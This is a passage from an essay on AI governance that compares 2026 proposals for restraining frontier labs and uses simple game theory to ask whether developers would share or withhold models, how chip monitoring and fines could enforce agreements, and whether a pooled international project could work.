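| Government review, August 2026 | Models, with US officials | None, as it is voluntary |
| State lawmakers' letter, September 2026 | Nothing specified | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Audit results, with the company's own board | None |
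| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Risk assessments and access for outside testers | The government could block training, if Congress passed the law |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, November 2026 | Evidence of safeguards | None yet, because the labs have not agreed on the limits |

None of these proposals gives the public a right to use a model, but some could narrow the gap indirectly. Under Amodei's waiting period, a developer might sell a new model to customers before using it to build a successor. A limit on capability would stop the leader at a level that its rivals, and eventually open-weight developers, could reach. But a developer could also spend the waiting period testing in private, and pacing might prolong a lead if it slowed the followers as much as the leader.

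Regular meetings between competitors also put the public at risk because the companies might agree to withhold their best models. Developers would be tempted to break that agreement, as they would an agreement to share, since one that sold its best model could take all the customers. But breaches would be easier to detect, because a forbidden model is visible as soon as it goes on sale, while a developer that secretly keeps a discovery may never be caught. Agreements to withhold could therefore be more stable than agreements to share. Competition law is the main obstacle to them. According to Gan, US Justice Department guidance allows qualifying joint research and standards work to be judged case by case. Gan would keep agreements about safety and the pace of research separate from agreements about prices or output.

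### Can anyone check that a rival is sharing?

In the sharing game, the longer a breach stays hidden, the harder it is to sustain sharing. If the rival takes n years to notice, the cheat gets 5 in each of those years, and sharing lasts only if wⁿ is at least 2/3. A developer with a weight of 0.9 therefore gains from a breach that stays hidden for four years, but not from one discovered after three. If the breach also has a 20 percent chance of winning for good, the developer gains even when it stays hidden for only two years.

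Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains how inspectors could monitor AI chips. Developers would notify their governments before large training runs, and data centres would report how their machines were used. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with a secret training run, and the auditor would learn this without seeing the chip's work. Inspectors could then visit to check the machines for tampering. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor compliance and promote access to AI and its benefits.

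Advanced chips are easier to track than most things, because many steps in making them involve only one to three companies in the world. But Belfield's plan assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. Closer scrutiny would begin at 10²⁶ training operations, a threshold that would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Monitoring chips would also catch only some kinds of cheating. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the laggard promises not to do research, and monitoring would reveal a large secret training run that broke that promise. But the leader promises to share what it finds, and an inspector who knows that 100,000 chips were busy in March still can't tell whether the researchers found a better training method and kept it secret. To check that, someone would have to work inside the company, read its internal results and compare its best model with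 what it had shared. Companies already resist this kind of scrutiny, as Anthropic did when it cut evidence from METR's report.

Agreements to share may not need perfect inspection. Stafford and Trager tested two versions of their model, one where the laggard could do research in secret and one where the leader could hide discoveries. Some agreements survived in both. A laggard that cheats still has to pay for its research and risks an accident that reveals the cheating. When the leader's discoveries are hidden, the two can agree on a schedule, such as one piece of knowledge every few periods, so that a missed delivery counts as a breach. The schedule can collapse through bad luck if the leader goes so long without a discovery that it has nothing left to share.

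### Penalties, leads and pooled work

A fine could replace some of the missing trust. In a single year of the sharing game, a developer gains 2 by breaking the agreement, so sharing is the better choice if the fine is certain and more than 2. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the fine has to be more than 8. If a breach might give a developer a permanent lead, the fine must be larger still, and it would be harder to collect. A court can fine OpenAI today, but it's less clear who could fine a company or country with that kind of lead.

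There is no such court between states, so Belfield would use chips as both reward and punishment. Only countries that submitted to inspection could import the most advanced chips. This would work best against countries that have to buy their chips abroad, and less well against the United States, whose companies design most of them. But American companies depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. A country that lost its supply would keep the chips it had already installed, so the punishment would take a year or two to hurt.

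Agreement is harder when one developer is ahead, because the leader has more to give than to receive. In the original game, each developer gets 2 without sharing. If the leader instead gets 2.5, it needs a weight of 0.8 rather than 0.67 to keep sharing. If it gets 3 on its own, it gains nothing from sharing, so the threat to end the agreement has no effect. The best time for an agreement on equal terms is therefore when developers are close together, as the leading American companies are now. Those companies have a much longer lead over most of the world, which is a reason to expect gifts and sales to other countries on the companies' terms, rather than mutual sharing.

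Larger gains from working together would help most. Developers that don't share repeat one another's failed experiments and pay separately for the same discoveries. If pooling raised the payoff from mutual sharing from 3 to 4 and changed nothing else, the smallest weight that sustains the agreement would fall from two thirds to one third. The agreement could also survive up to a two-thirds chance that a breach wins for good, instead of one third.

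Belfield suggests the fullest form of pooling, a single project run by the United States, its allies and their companies. Almost no one could pay alone for training runs that cost tens of billions of dollars, and members could not easily hide a separate frontier model if all the largest runs took place in shared, guarded buildings. Members would have to agree in advance on who could use the results, because a member that left would lose the chips. Outsiders would deal with one very large developer instead of several, with no competitor among its members to undercut its prices.
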